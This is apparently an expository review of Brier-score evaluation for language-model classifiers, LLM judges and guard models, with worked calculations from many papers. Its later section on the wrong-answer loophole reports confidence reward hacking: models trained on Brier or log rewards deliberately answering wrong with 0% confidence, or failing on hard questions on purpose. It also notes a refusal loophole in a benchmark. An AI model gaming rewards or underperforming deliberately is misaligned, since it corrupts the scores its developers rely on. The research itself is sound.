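With three or more labels, the prompt should ask for a probability for each label. If the model only reports 70% confidence in "refund", we can't tell how the remaining 30% is divided among the other labels.

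Models also use few distinct values when they write out probabilities. *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) found that three LLMs wrote only 16 to 23 distinct probabilities across 11 datasets, mostly ending in 0 or 5. The token probabilities of one of these models took 41,671 distinct values. The researchers suspect that the models learned people's preference for round numbers.

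Rounding a calibrated classifier's probabilities to the nearest 0.05 raises its expected Brier score by only about 0.05²/12, or 0.0002. The bigger problem is that models give very different cases the same probability. Suppose a model writes 95% for 600 emails and is right on 99% of one half and 91% of the other. The group is perfectly calibrated, but a model that gave the halves 99% and 91% would have a Brier score 0.04² = 0.0016 lower on these emails, all of it from resolution. This difference is small, but a company with a threshold of 0.97 could accept the second model's labels for 300 emails, with about three errors, and none of the first model's.

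Round numbers can also damage calibration when a label is rare. Suppose the legal-threat detector wrote "no, 95% sure" for the 990 emails it gave 0.002. Its Brier score on the 1,000 emails would rise from 0.0036 to 0.0059, and its skill score would fall from 0.64 to 0.41.

Asking for more digits doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimals, the confidence became worse at separating the classes in all six cases they tested. Beyazit and colleagues gave one model increasingly detailed instructions, which raised the number of distinct values from 28 to 179 but lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.66. They instead add random noise, fitted to data, to the model's numbers. This gives a company more thresholds, but noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the outcome adds its variance to the expected Brier score.

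### Repeated answers

An evaluator who sees only the answers can ask the same question k times and use the share that name the label. If the model names the label with probability p on each try, the share S has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/k. For an outcome y, the expected squared error is

E(S − y)² = (p − y)² + p(1 − p)/k

so sampling adds p(1 − p)/k to the Brier score:

| Samples | Added when p = 0.5 | Added when p = 0.9 |
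|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.0250 | 0.0090 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.0045 |

Suppose the model's probability p is always the true probability of the label and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Scoring p itself would give a Brier score of 0.167, while scoring the share of four sampled answers that name the label would give 0.208. The label applies only 83% of the time when all four answers name it, and still applies 17% of the time when none do. Replacing the five possible shares with the frequencies 0.17, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83 would lower the score to 0.194. The remaining gap of 0.028 from the score for p is lost resolution, which only more samples can recover.

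The answers also have to vary. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at a temperature of 0 the model gives practically the same answer every time, so the share is always 0 or 1 and the Brier score equals the error rate.

Plaud and colleagues found a way to score hidden probabilities with only one query per email. Some providers let users add a constant to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Subtracting ln(t/(1 − t)) from the logit of "yes" makes the model answer "yes" exactly when its probability of "yes", renormalised over the two answers, is at least t. The evaluator draws t at random between 0 and 1 for each email. The penalty is 2t for a wrong "yes", 2(1 − t) for a wrong "no", and 0 for a right answer. By Schervish's result, the average penalty is the Brier score.

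The random thresholds add noise. For a calibrated classifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.90, the standard error of the score on 1,000 emails would rise from 0.0076 to 0.0095. The method gives the score for the whole test set, but a company can't see the probability for an individual email.

### Asking whether the answer is true

In the fourth method, the evaluator uses a second query to show the model the email and the label it proposed, and asks whether the label is correct. The evaluator then reads the probability of the token "true", or asks for a number if the provider hides token probabilities. Either way, the result is a confidence in the proposed label and needs the same conversion as before.

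The method improves resolution only if the model can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Kim and Kang tested this by putting answers in the prompt and having the model write only the probability. The stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was biased toward the model's own wrong answers. If the model can't identify wrong answers in the second query, the best it can do is give every answer the same probability, equal to its accuracy.

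### Merdjanovska and colleagues on sparse confidence

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied how evaluation is affected when a model gives only a few distinct confidence values. They tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four datasets. On SST-2, a set of 872 movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, Qwen wrote only eight distinct confidence values, and it wrote exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews.

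Each method was judged by its accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected when the least confident answers are rejected first. A larger area under the curve is better. On SST-2, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold rejected 39.7%, so a company that needs 98% accuracy would have to send another 16% of its cases to a person.

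Researchers often connect such points with straight lines, as if a company could reject part of a group with the same confidence. The correct curve stays flat until the next threshold. The choice hardly matters for thousands of distinct values, but it changed the ranking of the methods for Qwen. These are the areas, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Straight lines | Rank | Steps | Rank |
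|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of four samples | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Verbalised confidence for two best guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Average verbalised confidence of four samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Token probabilities | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

The share of four samples fell from first to last. It can take the fewest distinct values, so the straight lines inflated its score the most.

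Their remedy, "verbalization logprobs", uses the probabilities of the digits that the model writes. Suppose the model writes 95%, but its first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and its second digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The average first digit is 8.7 and the average second digit is 4, so the confidence becomes 87 + 4 = 91%. (This treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation.)

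The number of distinct values rose from at most 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. The area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as for the average of four samples, but the method cost 1.7 times as much as a plain answer, while averaging cost 6.8 times as much. On SST-2, reaching 98% accuracy now required rejecting only 28.1% of the answers. The method needs token probabilities, so it couldn't be tested on Claude, whose provider didn't return them.

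Merdjanovska and colleagues report the AUC, the ECE and the rejection curves, but not the Brier score. Their remedy left the ECE almost unchanged (0.234 against 0.235), so any improvement in the Brier score would probably have to come from resolution. The ECE is a poor guide here anyway, because random confidence values had a better ECE (0.223) than the remedy. Random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an expected Brier score of 0.333, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

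### Recalibration and the labelled cases it needs

Whatever the source, an evaluator with labelled cases can adjust the probabilities afterwards. The two standard methods change the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

temperature scaling: new log-odds = log-odds ÷ T

Platt scaling: new log-odds = a × log-odds + b

The evaluator chooses T, or a and b, to get the best log score on the labelled cases. For the refund classifier that gives 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time, a T of 2.09 turns 0.99 into 0.90, which corrects the overconfidence. For a yes-or-no label, both methods keep the emails in the same order by probability (if a is positive), so they can lower the calibration term but leave resolution unchanged. They also can't separate emails that all have a confidence of 95%.

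Temperature scaling never changes a probability of 0.5. If an LLM gives 0.5 to emails that have only a 1% chance of being threats, correcting this requires the shift b. Estienne and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often ineffective for LLMs that they hadn't fine-tuned. Adding a separate shift for each label worked much better, which suggests that the models had mainly misjudged how common the labels were.

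The results also depended on how many labelled cases they had. They measured the log score relative to the base-rate forecast, so 1 means no skill and lower is better:

| Model and dataset | Before | After, few cases | After, many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 on Banking77 | 2.24 | 0.60 (154 cases) | 0.48 (2,464 cases) |
| Qwen2.5 on SST-2 | 0.32 | 0.43 (32 cases) | 0.20 (512 cases) |

Llama's probabilities were so bad that recalibrating them with about two cases per label improved them greatly. Qwen's were already good, and recalibrating them with 32 reviews made them worse.

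Small labels are the hardest to recalibrate, because the estimated shift for a label depends mostly on its positive cases. The shift's standard error is at least about 1/√n for n positives. With four positives this is 0.5, so a shift that should turn a probability into 1% could easily produce 0.4% or 2.7%. Sun and colleagues needed at least 40 labelled cases to recalibrate, on tasks where about two thirds of the cases were positive. But if 1% of emails are threats, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of containing none. The best-fitting shift is then minus infinity, which gives every email a probability of 0.

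The labelled cases used for recalibration must also be ones the model wasn't fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on a few examples makes an LLM overconfident on other texts but not on those examples, so recalibrating on them changes nothing. Estienne and colleagues fine-tuned on 70% of their cases, fitted T on the other 30%, then fine-tuned again on all the cases and kept the same T. With 154 Banking77 questions, this lowered Llama's relative log score from 1.05 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.50 without changing the error rate.

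A company that lacks positive cases may still know the base rate from past records. In earlier work, Estienne and colleagues showed that known label frequencies are enough to estimate the shifts without labelled texts. If 1% of emails have the label, the company could choose b so that the average probability over its unlabelled emails is 0.01. This corrects the average but not overconfidence, and measuring that still requires labelled cases.

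## What have Brier comparisons of language-model classifiers found?

Published Brier scores for LLM classifiers depend heavily on how the researchers turned the model's output into probabilities, and changing that step alone can reverse the ranking of two models. Few studies report the base-rate forecast's score on the same cases, so readers often can't tell whether a score is good. Even fewer report scores for individual labels.

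### Seven confidence scores for black-box models

Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of building a confidence score for yes-or-no questions when the user sees only an LLM's answers. Nine LLMs answered 1,000 questions about short passages (BoolQ), 1,000 about whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and 890 about medical research (PubMedQA). Between 62% and 66% of the cases were positive. They tested each score on 30% of the cases, about 300 per dataset, and used the rest for fitting.

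The simplest score is the model's stated confidence, converted into a probability of the positive answer. Most of the other scores need ten queries per case, in which the model answers either ten rewordings of the question or ten narrower questions, such as whether two sentences share most of their words. The answers are then averaged or combined using logistic regression.

The extra queries usually did not improve the ranking of the cases. Fitted rewordings ranked them better than verbalised confidence in 9 of 25 combinations of model and dataset, and fitted sub-questions did so in 4. The gains came mostly from weaker models. Recalibrated sub-question scores had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than verbalised confidence in 15 of the 25 combinations. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed 25 times lands heads at least 15 times about one time in five.

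Sun and colleagues don't report Brier scores, but their table is enough to work one out for GPT-5-nano. They measure ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. On BoolQ, GPT-5-nano had an accuracy of 0.623 and an area of 0.812. A program that gave every case the same "yes" would get these numbers if 62.3% of cases were positive. Its curve would have two end points, at precisions of 1 and 0.623, and the area under a straight line between them is (1 + 0.623)/2. The numbers for the other two datasets match in the same way.

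Sun and colleagues rescale the area so that a random ranking should get 0 and a perfect one 1, but this program, which always writes the same percentage, gets 0.50. By Yates's formula for constant forecasts, its Brier score is 0.235 and its skill score is 0 if it always writes 62.3%. If it always writes 95%, its Brier score is 0.342 and its skill score is −0.46.

### Guaranteed scores for LLM judges

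In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculated upper bounds on the Brier scores of five LLM judges that decide whether a text is safe. The judges are versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge's predicted probabilities are its token probabilities for the two labels, rescaled to sum to 1.

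The limits hold with 95% confidence for new cases from the same source. They combine the judge's score on its training cases with a penalty for the amount of information that fine-tuning added to the model. If s is the score on n training cases and S is the unknown expected score on new ones, one equivalent form is

s ln(s/S) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − S)) ≤ (C + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)) ÷ n

where C is about 0.69 for every bit needed to describe the changes to the model. The left side is 0 when S equals s and grows as they move apart, so S must be close to s if the changes take few bits and there are many cases.

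Ordinary fine-tuning changes so many bits that the limit is 1, which says nothing. Lamb and colleagues therefore restricted the changes severely. In the extreme case, the update to the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard takes 80 bits. With 792 training cases and a training score of 0.12, C is about 63 and the limit is about 0.30. (The published limit for this judge is 0.322, partly because the full description takes a few more bits.)

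The table gives the range over the five judges for each of four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Training cases | Test cases | Test score, ordinary fine-tuning | Test score, most compressed | Guaranteed limit, most compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 196 | 0.078–0.101 | 0.118–0.141 | 0.307–0.337 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 336 | 0.072–0.094 | 0.104–0.142 | 0.217–0.267 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 1,925 | 0.081–0.087 | 0.118–0.182 | 0.142–0.224 |
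| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 33,396 | 0.100–0.103 | 0.122–0.147 | 0.129–0.160 |

Lamb and colleagues count limits below 1 as informative, but a program that always answers 0.5 always scores 0.25. On Egida, the limits for all five judges are above 0.25. The base-rate forecast is a harder standard. If 30% of the OpenAI prompts were harmful, it would score 0.21, and none of the five limits there would guarantee a better score.

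An ordinary test set can give a tighter upper limit on the Brier score than the training cases do. For N test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% limit of the test score plus √(ln 20 ÷ (2N)). The smallest compressed judge scored 0.125 on the 196 Egida test cases, so its limit is 0.125 + 0.087 = 0.212, compared with 0.307 from its training cases. On BeaverTails, both methods give a limit of 0.129. Lamb and colleagues object that held-out cases are lost for training, and that a limit from a test set doesn't explain why some models generalise better than others. Both points are fair, but a company with a few hundred labelled cases seems better off testing on some of them.

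The paper gives Murphy's decomposition but reports only total scores, so it is unclear how much the compressed judges lost in calibration and how much in resolution. The benchmarks sort harmful content into 8 to 14 categories, such as self-harm and privacy violations, but the scores cover only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". A judge could miss a rare category completely with little effect on its score.

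### Guard models and harmless prompts

Guard models are judges that screen the requests to a chatbot and its answers. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared twelve published guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models use the token probability of a verdict such as "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text itself would be under each label:

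P(unsafe) = P(text given "unsafe") ÷ (P(text given "unsafe") + P(text given "safe"))

The average Brier scores ranged from 0.085 to 0.207. LLaDA-Guard had a lower average than the other top classifiers, such as Qwen3Guard, and a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard (0.088 against 0.138). But Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.941 against 0.927. Recalibration might therefore remove part of LLaDA-Guard's advantage in Brier score, and the separate terms of the score would show how much.

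The average also includes PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". PHTest has no positive cases, so its skill score is undefined, and a model that hardly ever flags anything does very well on it. ShieldGemma 27B was right on 98% of these prompts, but its average F1 on the six mixed collections was only 0.36, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard. Granite Guardian 2B flagged too often and was right on only 28% of the harmless prompts. Reporting PHTest separately, as a score over negatives, would be clearer.

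LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. If the true share is 5%, a text that is equally probable under both labels should get an unsafe probability of 0.05, but the formula gives it 0.5. Subtracting ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, from the log-odds could correct this.

Guard models that reason before they answer may not give useful probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1, so its Brier score would be close to its error rate. A similar model that only wrote the label had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. When at most 1% of harmless texts could be flagged, the reasoning model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

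Brier scores for guard models aren't always comparable, because they can be computed against different targets. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the first few tokens of an LLM's answer to estimate how risky the whole answer will be, and scores the estimate against a target built from 16 sampled continuations. If the target is the share of continuations that are unsafe, the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true risk μ is μ(1 − μ)/16, which is at most 0.016. Against a single yes-or-no outcome, the same forecaster's expected score is μ(1 − μ), which can be as high as 0.25.

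### Judges that choose between two answers

Other LLM judges decide which of two answers is better. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses the Brier score and the log score to grade panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks with 350 to 2,985 pairs. The researchers randomise which answer comes first, so each position should win about half the time and the base-rate forecast should have a Brier score of about 0.25, which makes the scores easy to interpret.

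Choosing the best judge from such a panel is risky, though. Suppose that 38 judges are equally good, and that each is calibrated and gives its choice a probability of 0.90. The standard error on 350 pairs is then 0.013, and if their errors were independent, the winner would look almost 0.03 better than it really is. (Judges tend to find the same pairs hard, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

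*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares two sources of probabilities on 490 pairs. These are the results when the judge wrote down the probability that answer A was better:

| Range of stated probability | Average stated probability | How often A won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
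| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The average gap was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. The token probabilities also seem to have had little resolution. Pairs with an average token probability of 0.03 went to A 31% of the time, and those with 0.69 went to A 36%.

Even the better method isn't very good. If each bin held a fifth of the pairs, its calibration term would be 0.019, its resolution term 0.043 and its Brier score 0.224, for a skill score of only 0.10.

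*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains a small linear model on the judge's internal activations to minimise the Brier score. This method doesn't need repeated samples, but it does need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely offer.

### Prompt ensembles

An earlier line of work tried to improve an LLM's probabilities by changing the prompt. Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, wrote several instructions with the same meaning, ran the model with each and averaged the resulting probabilities. They chose the weights w of the prompts by maximising

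Σ w × (log-likelihood of the validation labels under that prompt) − Σ w ln w

The first sum favours prompts that work well on a small labelled set, and the second favours equal weights. With more labelled cases, the first sum dominates and the weight moves to the single best prompt. These are the Brier scores of MPT-30B, an open model, on two sets of reviews:

| Method | Amazon reviews | IMDb film reviews |
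|---|---|---|
| One prompt chosen at random | 0.083 | 0.374 |
| Equal weights | 0.076 | 0.341 |
| Prompt with the best validation accuracy | 0.070 | 0.289 |
| Fitted weights | 0.070 | 0.277 |

On Amazon reviews, the fitted weights did no better than the best single prompt. On IMDb they did better, but every score in the column is worse than 0.25, the Brier score for always giving a probability of 0.5.

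The IMDb Brier scores are strange because every method had an F1 above 0.92. A classifier that picks the more probable label and is right 92% of the time can't have a Brier score above about 0.31, since the squared error is at most 0.25 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The F1 was probably computed at a threshold other than 0.5. If so, the model ranked the reviews very well (its AUC was 0.97) but leaned heavily towards one label. A single shift of the log-odds, like those that worked for Estienne and colleagues, might have helped more than mixing prompts.

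### A published table as skill scores

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, had three 7-billion-parameter LLMs sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. The models were Mistral 7B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and BioMistral, which was trained further on medical articles. They calculated the probabilities in two ways. The summed method adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a label's name, as Estienne and colleagues did. The averaged method divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that a long name like "CONCLUSIONS" (five tokens) isn't at a disadvantage to "RESULTS" (three).

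They don't report the base-rate score, but it follows from another number in their table. A program that guesses labels at random in proportion to their frequency would be right 26.1% of the time, and this accuracy is the sum of the squared base rates. On the 0-to-2 scale, which the reported scores fit, the base-rate forecast scores

Σ d(1 − d) = 1 − Σ d² = 1 − 0.261 = 0.739

With this reference, the table converts the reported scores into skill scores. It covers the models at their usual 16-bit precision and two prompts, one that marks the sentence with delimiters and one that doesn't:

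| Model | Prompt | Brier, summed | Skill, summed | Brier, averaged | Skill, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | Delimited | 0.571 | 0.23 | 0.468 | 0.37 |
| BioMistral | Delimited | 0.546 | 0.26 | 0.615 | 0.17 |
| Mistral base | Delimited | 0.755 | −0.02 | 0.761 | −0.03 |
| Mistral Instruct | Bare | 0.532 | 0.28 | 0.526 | 0.29 |
| BioMistral | Bare | 0.448 | 0.39 | 0.562 | 0.24 |
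| Mistral base | Bare | 0.611 | 0.17 | 0.703 | 0.05 |

Skill scores do not change the ranking within each method, because every score has the same denominator. But they show that the base model with the delimited prompt did worse than a forecaster who never reads the sentences, even though its accuracy of 36% was slightly higher than the 33.5% from always choosing the most common label.

BioMistral has a better Brier score than Mistral Instruct with both prompts when the researchers sum the log-probabilities of each name's tokens, but a worse one with both when they average them. Accuracy hardly changes for either model. Averaging makes all the probabilities less extreme. If every name had four tokens, it would be the same as temperature scaling with T = 4, which turns 0.99 into 0.76 for a two-way choice. Mistral Instruct needed a correction like this, since its best temperatures under summing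 were between 2.2 and 4.6. BioMistral's were only 1.25 to 1.67, so averaging made it underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin suggest this explanation but didn't fit a temperature under averaging, so they can't say which model would be better once both were recalibrated.

They also fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a much smaller model, on about 176,000 labelled sentences. Its Brier score was 0.254, but on a different sample. That sample had 400 sentences per label, so each label's base-rate score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the total is 0.80. This gives PubMedBERT a skill score of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for the best LLM in the table. The comparison is unequal because the LLMs had only five examples in the prompt, but the result agrees with what Henning and colleagues found for news topics.

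The paper gives F1 scores for each label but not Brier scores, and it doesn't list the label counts of the main sample. One split that matches both the 33.5% and the 26.1% is 33.5%, 33%, 15%, 10% and 8.5%. The labels' base-rate scores would then be 0.223, 0.221, 0.128, 0.090 and 0.078. The two common labels would account for 60% of the total, so a model could be useless on the rarest label with little effect on its total score. The F1 scores suggest that this matters, since the base model, with summing and the delimited prompt, had an F1 of 0.56 on methods and 0.01 on conclusions.

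### A ranking that changes across datasets

Ranking classifiers by skill score instead of Brier score can change their order when they were tested on different cases. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* recalibrated four LLMs with isotonic regression, which lowered their Brier scores by an average of 28% on events in Cameroon and 17% on events in Nigeria. Temperature scaling hardly helped. The best scores after recalibration were 0.116 for Llama in Nigeria and 0.182 for OLMo in Cameroon, and the paper describes the models as less reliable in Cameroon.

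The paper's formula uses the probability of a "positive class" that it doesn't define, but the discussion suggests that "positive" means the model's label was right. If so, the base rate is the model's accuracy. Llama was right on 86.5% of the Nigerian events, so forecasting 0.865 for every event would score 0.865 × 0.135 = 0.117. OLMo was right on 57.5% of the events in Cameroon, so forecasting 0.575 for every event would score 0.244. The skill scores would then be about 0.01 for Llama and 0.25 for OLMo. Llama's confidence would therefore be almost no help in identifying its wrong answers, although its Brier score is much better than OLMo's.

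### Token probabilities or verbalised confidence?

The studies disagree about whether token probabilities or verbalised confidence is better. Sun and colleagues could read token probabilities for two models, and for both models these probabilities ranked the cases slightly better than verbalised confidence, by 0.003 to 0.050 in the area under the precision-recall curve. In the comparison of 490 pairs, verbalised confidence was clearly better. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost no difference once they drew the rejection curves correctly, and Kim and Kang could reverse the result by changing the prompt.

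Part of the disagreement comes from comparing raw probabilities. *The Silent Vote* (2026) attributes much of the overconfidence of token probabilities to renormalising over the allowed labels. Temperature scaling can correct this overconfidence, but it can't separate cases that were given the same verbalised confidence, so recalibration can improve token probabilities more. A company that has labelled cases and access to token probabilities should probably start with token probabilities. Without labelled cases, verbalised confidence may be the safer choice.

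That advice is based mostly on ranking measures and calibration gaps. A better test would score both sources on the same cases, before and after recalibration, and report the Brier score with its component terms. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* recommends that researchers at least state which source they tested. It notes that users and other programs usually see only the text the model writes.

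### Are there enough cases per label?

Many of the published gaps are small compared with the noise. For the judges, the table assumes that the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.24, as they would for a calibrated classifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.90. For the medical sentences, it uses the largest standard error possible for a score between 0 and 2.

| Comparison | Test cases | Gap in Brier score | Standard error of one score |
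|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst judge, Egida | 196 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Best and worst judge, OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Best and worst judge, Aegis 2.0 | 1,925 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Best and worst judge, BeaverTails | 33,396 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| BioMistral and Mistral Instruct, delimited prompt, summed | 2,000 | 0.025 | at most 0.02 |
| BioMistral and Mistral Instruct, bare prompt, summed | 2,000 | 0.084 | at most 0.02 |
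| BioMistral at 16 and at 4 bits, bare prompt, summed | 2,000 | 0.008 | at most 0.02 |

Only the gaps on BeaverTails and the gap between BioMistral and Mistral Instruct with the bare prompt are larger than two standard errors. A paired comparison would be more precise and might confirm some of the others, but Rasmussen and Qin calculated paired intervals only for accuracy and F1, and they warn against relying on small differences in the Brier score. The judges' scores under ordinary fine-tuning are also a little too good, because Lamb and colleagues report the version of each judge with the lowest test score.

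These sample sizes cover all labels together, and none of the Brier tables above breaks the score down by label. Egida has nine categories of harm, so its 196 test cases would average about 22 per category even if every case were harmful. In the conflict data from Cameroon, violence against civilians and battles account for 701 of 1,000 events, leaving 299 for the other four labels. For Nigeria, the researchers discuss F1 scores for protests based on only 21 events. In the earlier example, detecting a gap of 0.01 between two classifiers took about 500 cases, and none of these labels has nearly that many.

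## What changes when the model's own answers or forecasts are scored?

When researchers score a model's confidence in its own answers, the label is whether the model's answer was correct. The base rate is the model's accuracy, so two models that answer the same questions can have different uncertainty terms. At 95% accuracy the term is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and at 60% it is 0.24.

A model that is 95% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475. Its skill score is 0 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and is right on 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. Its accuracy is 60%, its Brier score is (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 and its skill score is 0.38. A user who checked only the answers with a confidence of 0.3 would catch 35 of the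 40 mistakes in every 100 answers. The first model is better for someone who can't check any answers.

For a yes-or-no question, scoring the correctness of the answer instead of the label changes the baseline but not the Brier score.

### The wrong-answer loophole

A model can get a perfect score of 0 for its confidence by answering every question wrongly on purpose and stating 0% each time. A model that tries its best and reports its true chance p of being right has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 if p is 0.6.

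A model can get a perfect Brier score by answering wrong on purpose and reporting zero confidence. In a test, its low accuracy would reveal this trick, but the problem is bigger when developers train a model on the score. Reinforcement learning gives each answer a numerical reward and makes high-reward behavior more common. If the reward is minus the Brier score, failing on purpose gets 0, while an honest attempt that has probability p of being correct, and reports p as its confidence, gets −p(1 − p) on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". A model could also try its best on easy questions and fail on purpose on hard ones, and they report that this happened on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.

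The remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward of an honest attempt is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which always rises with p, so trying harder pays. The bonus has to be large enough, though. If the Brier penalty counts k times as much, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, the model would do better to fail on purpose whenever its chance is below 50%.

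Tan and colleagues prove a simple test for rewards built on proper scores. As confidence approaches 0, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. The plain Brier reward fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for right answers brings both to 0, so the reward just passes. The log score fails with any finite bonus because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0.

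*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which proposed the reward with the bonus of 1, tested the Brier and log versions on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the log version soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence to nearly every question. Its accuracy was 0, but its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.00. The model trained with the Brier version kept an accuracy of 34.4%, with a Brier score of 0.22 and an ECE of 0.02. If it had stated 34.4% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.226, so its confidence hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

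The Brier part of the reward may not be needed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier reward with rewards for correct answers and for "coverage", the share of questions a model can answer within a given error rate. Removing the Brier part had little effect or helped.

### ConfTuner's tokenised Brier loss

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the loophole in another way. Their method trains only the confidence that follows an answer the model has already written, so the loss doesn't reward choosing a wrong answer. The model can write any whole percentage from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability that it writes the value cᵢ, the loss is

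loss = Σ wᵢ (y − cᵢ)²

which is the average Brier score over everything the model might write. If the answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected loss is

p(1 − p) + Σ wᵢ (cᵢ − p)²

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from p, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest member. The best the model can do is therefore to put all the weight on the value nearest to p. If p is 0.667, always writing 67% adds only 0.00001 to the loss. Writing 57% half the time and 77% the other half adds 0.010, although those values also average 67%. (A model trained perfectly in this way would leave no spread in the digit probabilities, which Merdjanovska and colleagues use to get finer confidence values.)

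Li and colleagues trained three small LLMs on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The table gives averages over all five datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
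| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both ECE and AUC improved for every model, so the training did more than lower the confidence. But with an AUC below 0.7, wrong answers still often received higher confidence than right ones. Li and colleagues trained on a Brier loss but evaluated with ECE and AUC, so the gain in Brier score is unknown.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 LLMs 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about spatial reasoning, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known text. The rest were "unknowable", such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models chose one of four answers and stated the probability that it was right.

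Random guessing with 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which the benchmark uses as its baseline. It treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would improve the scores of models that refuse hard questions. This creates a small loophole. Lower scores are better, and a refusal scores 0.1875 on average, while an answer with an honest confidence of 50% scores 0.25. Refusing therefore gives a better expected score whenever the chance of being right is between 25% and 75%. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, 18.7% of the time, but probably not to improve its score, since most refusals on word questions were about copyright.

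The last two columns of the table use each model's own accuracy as the base rate:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Score of its own base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
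| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
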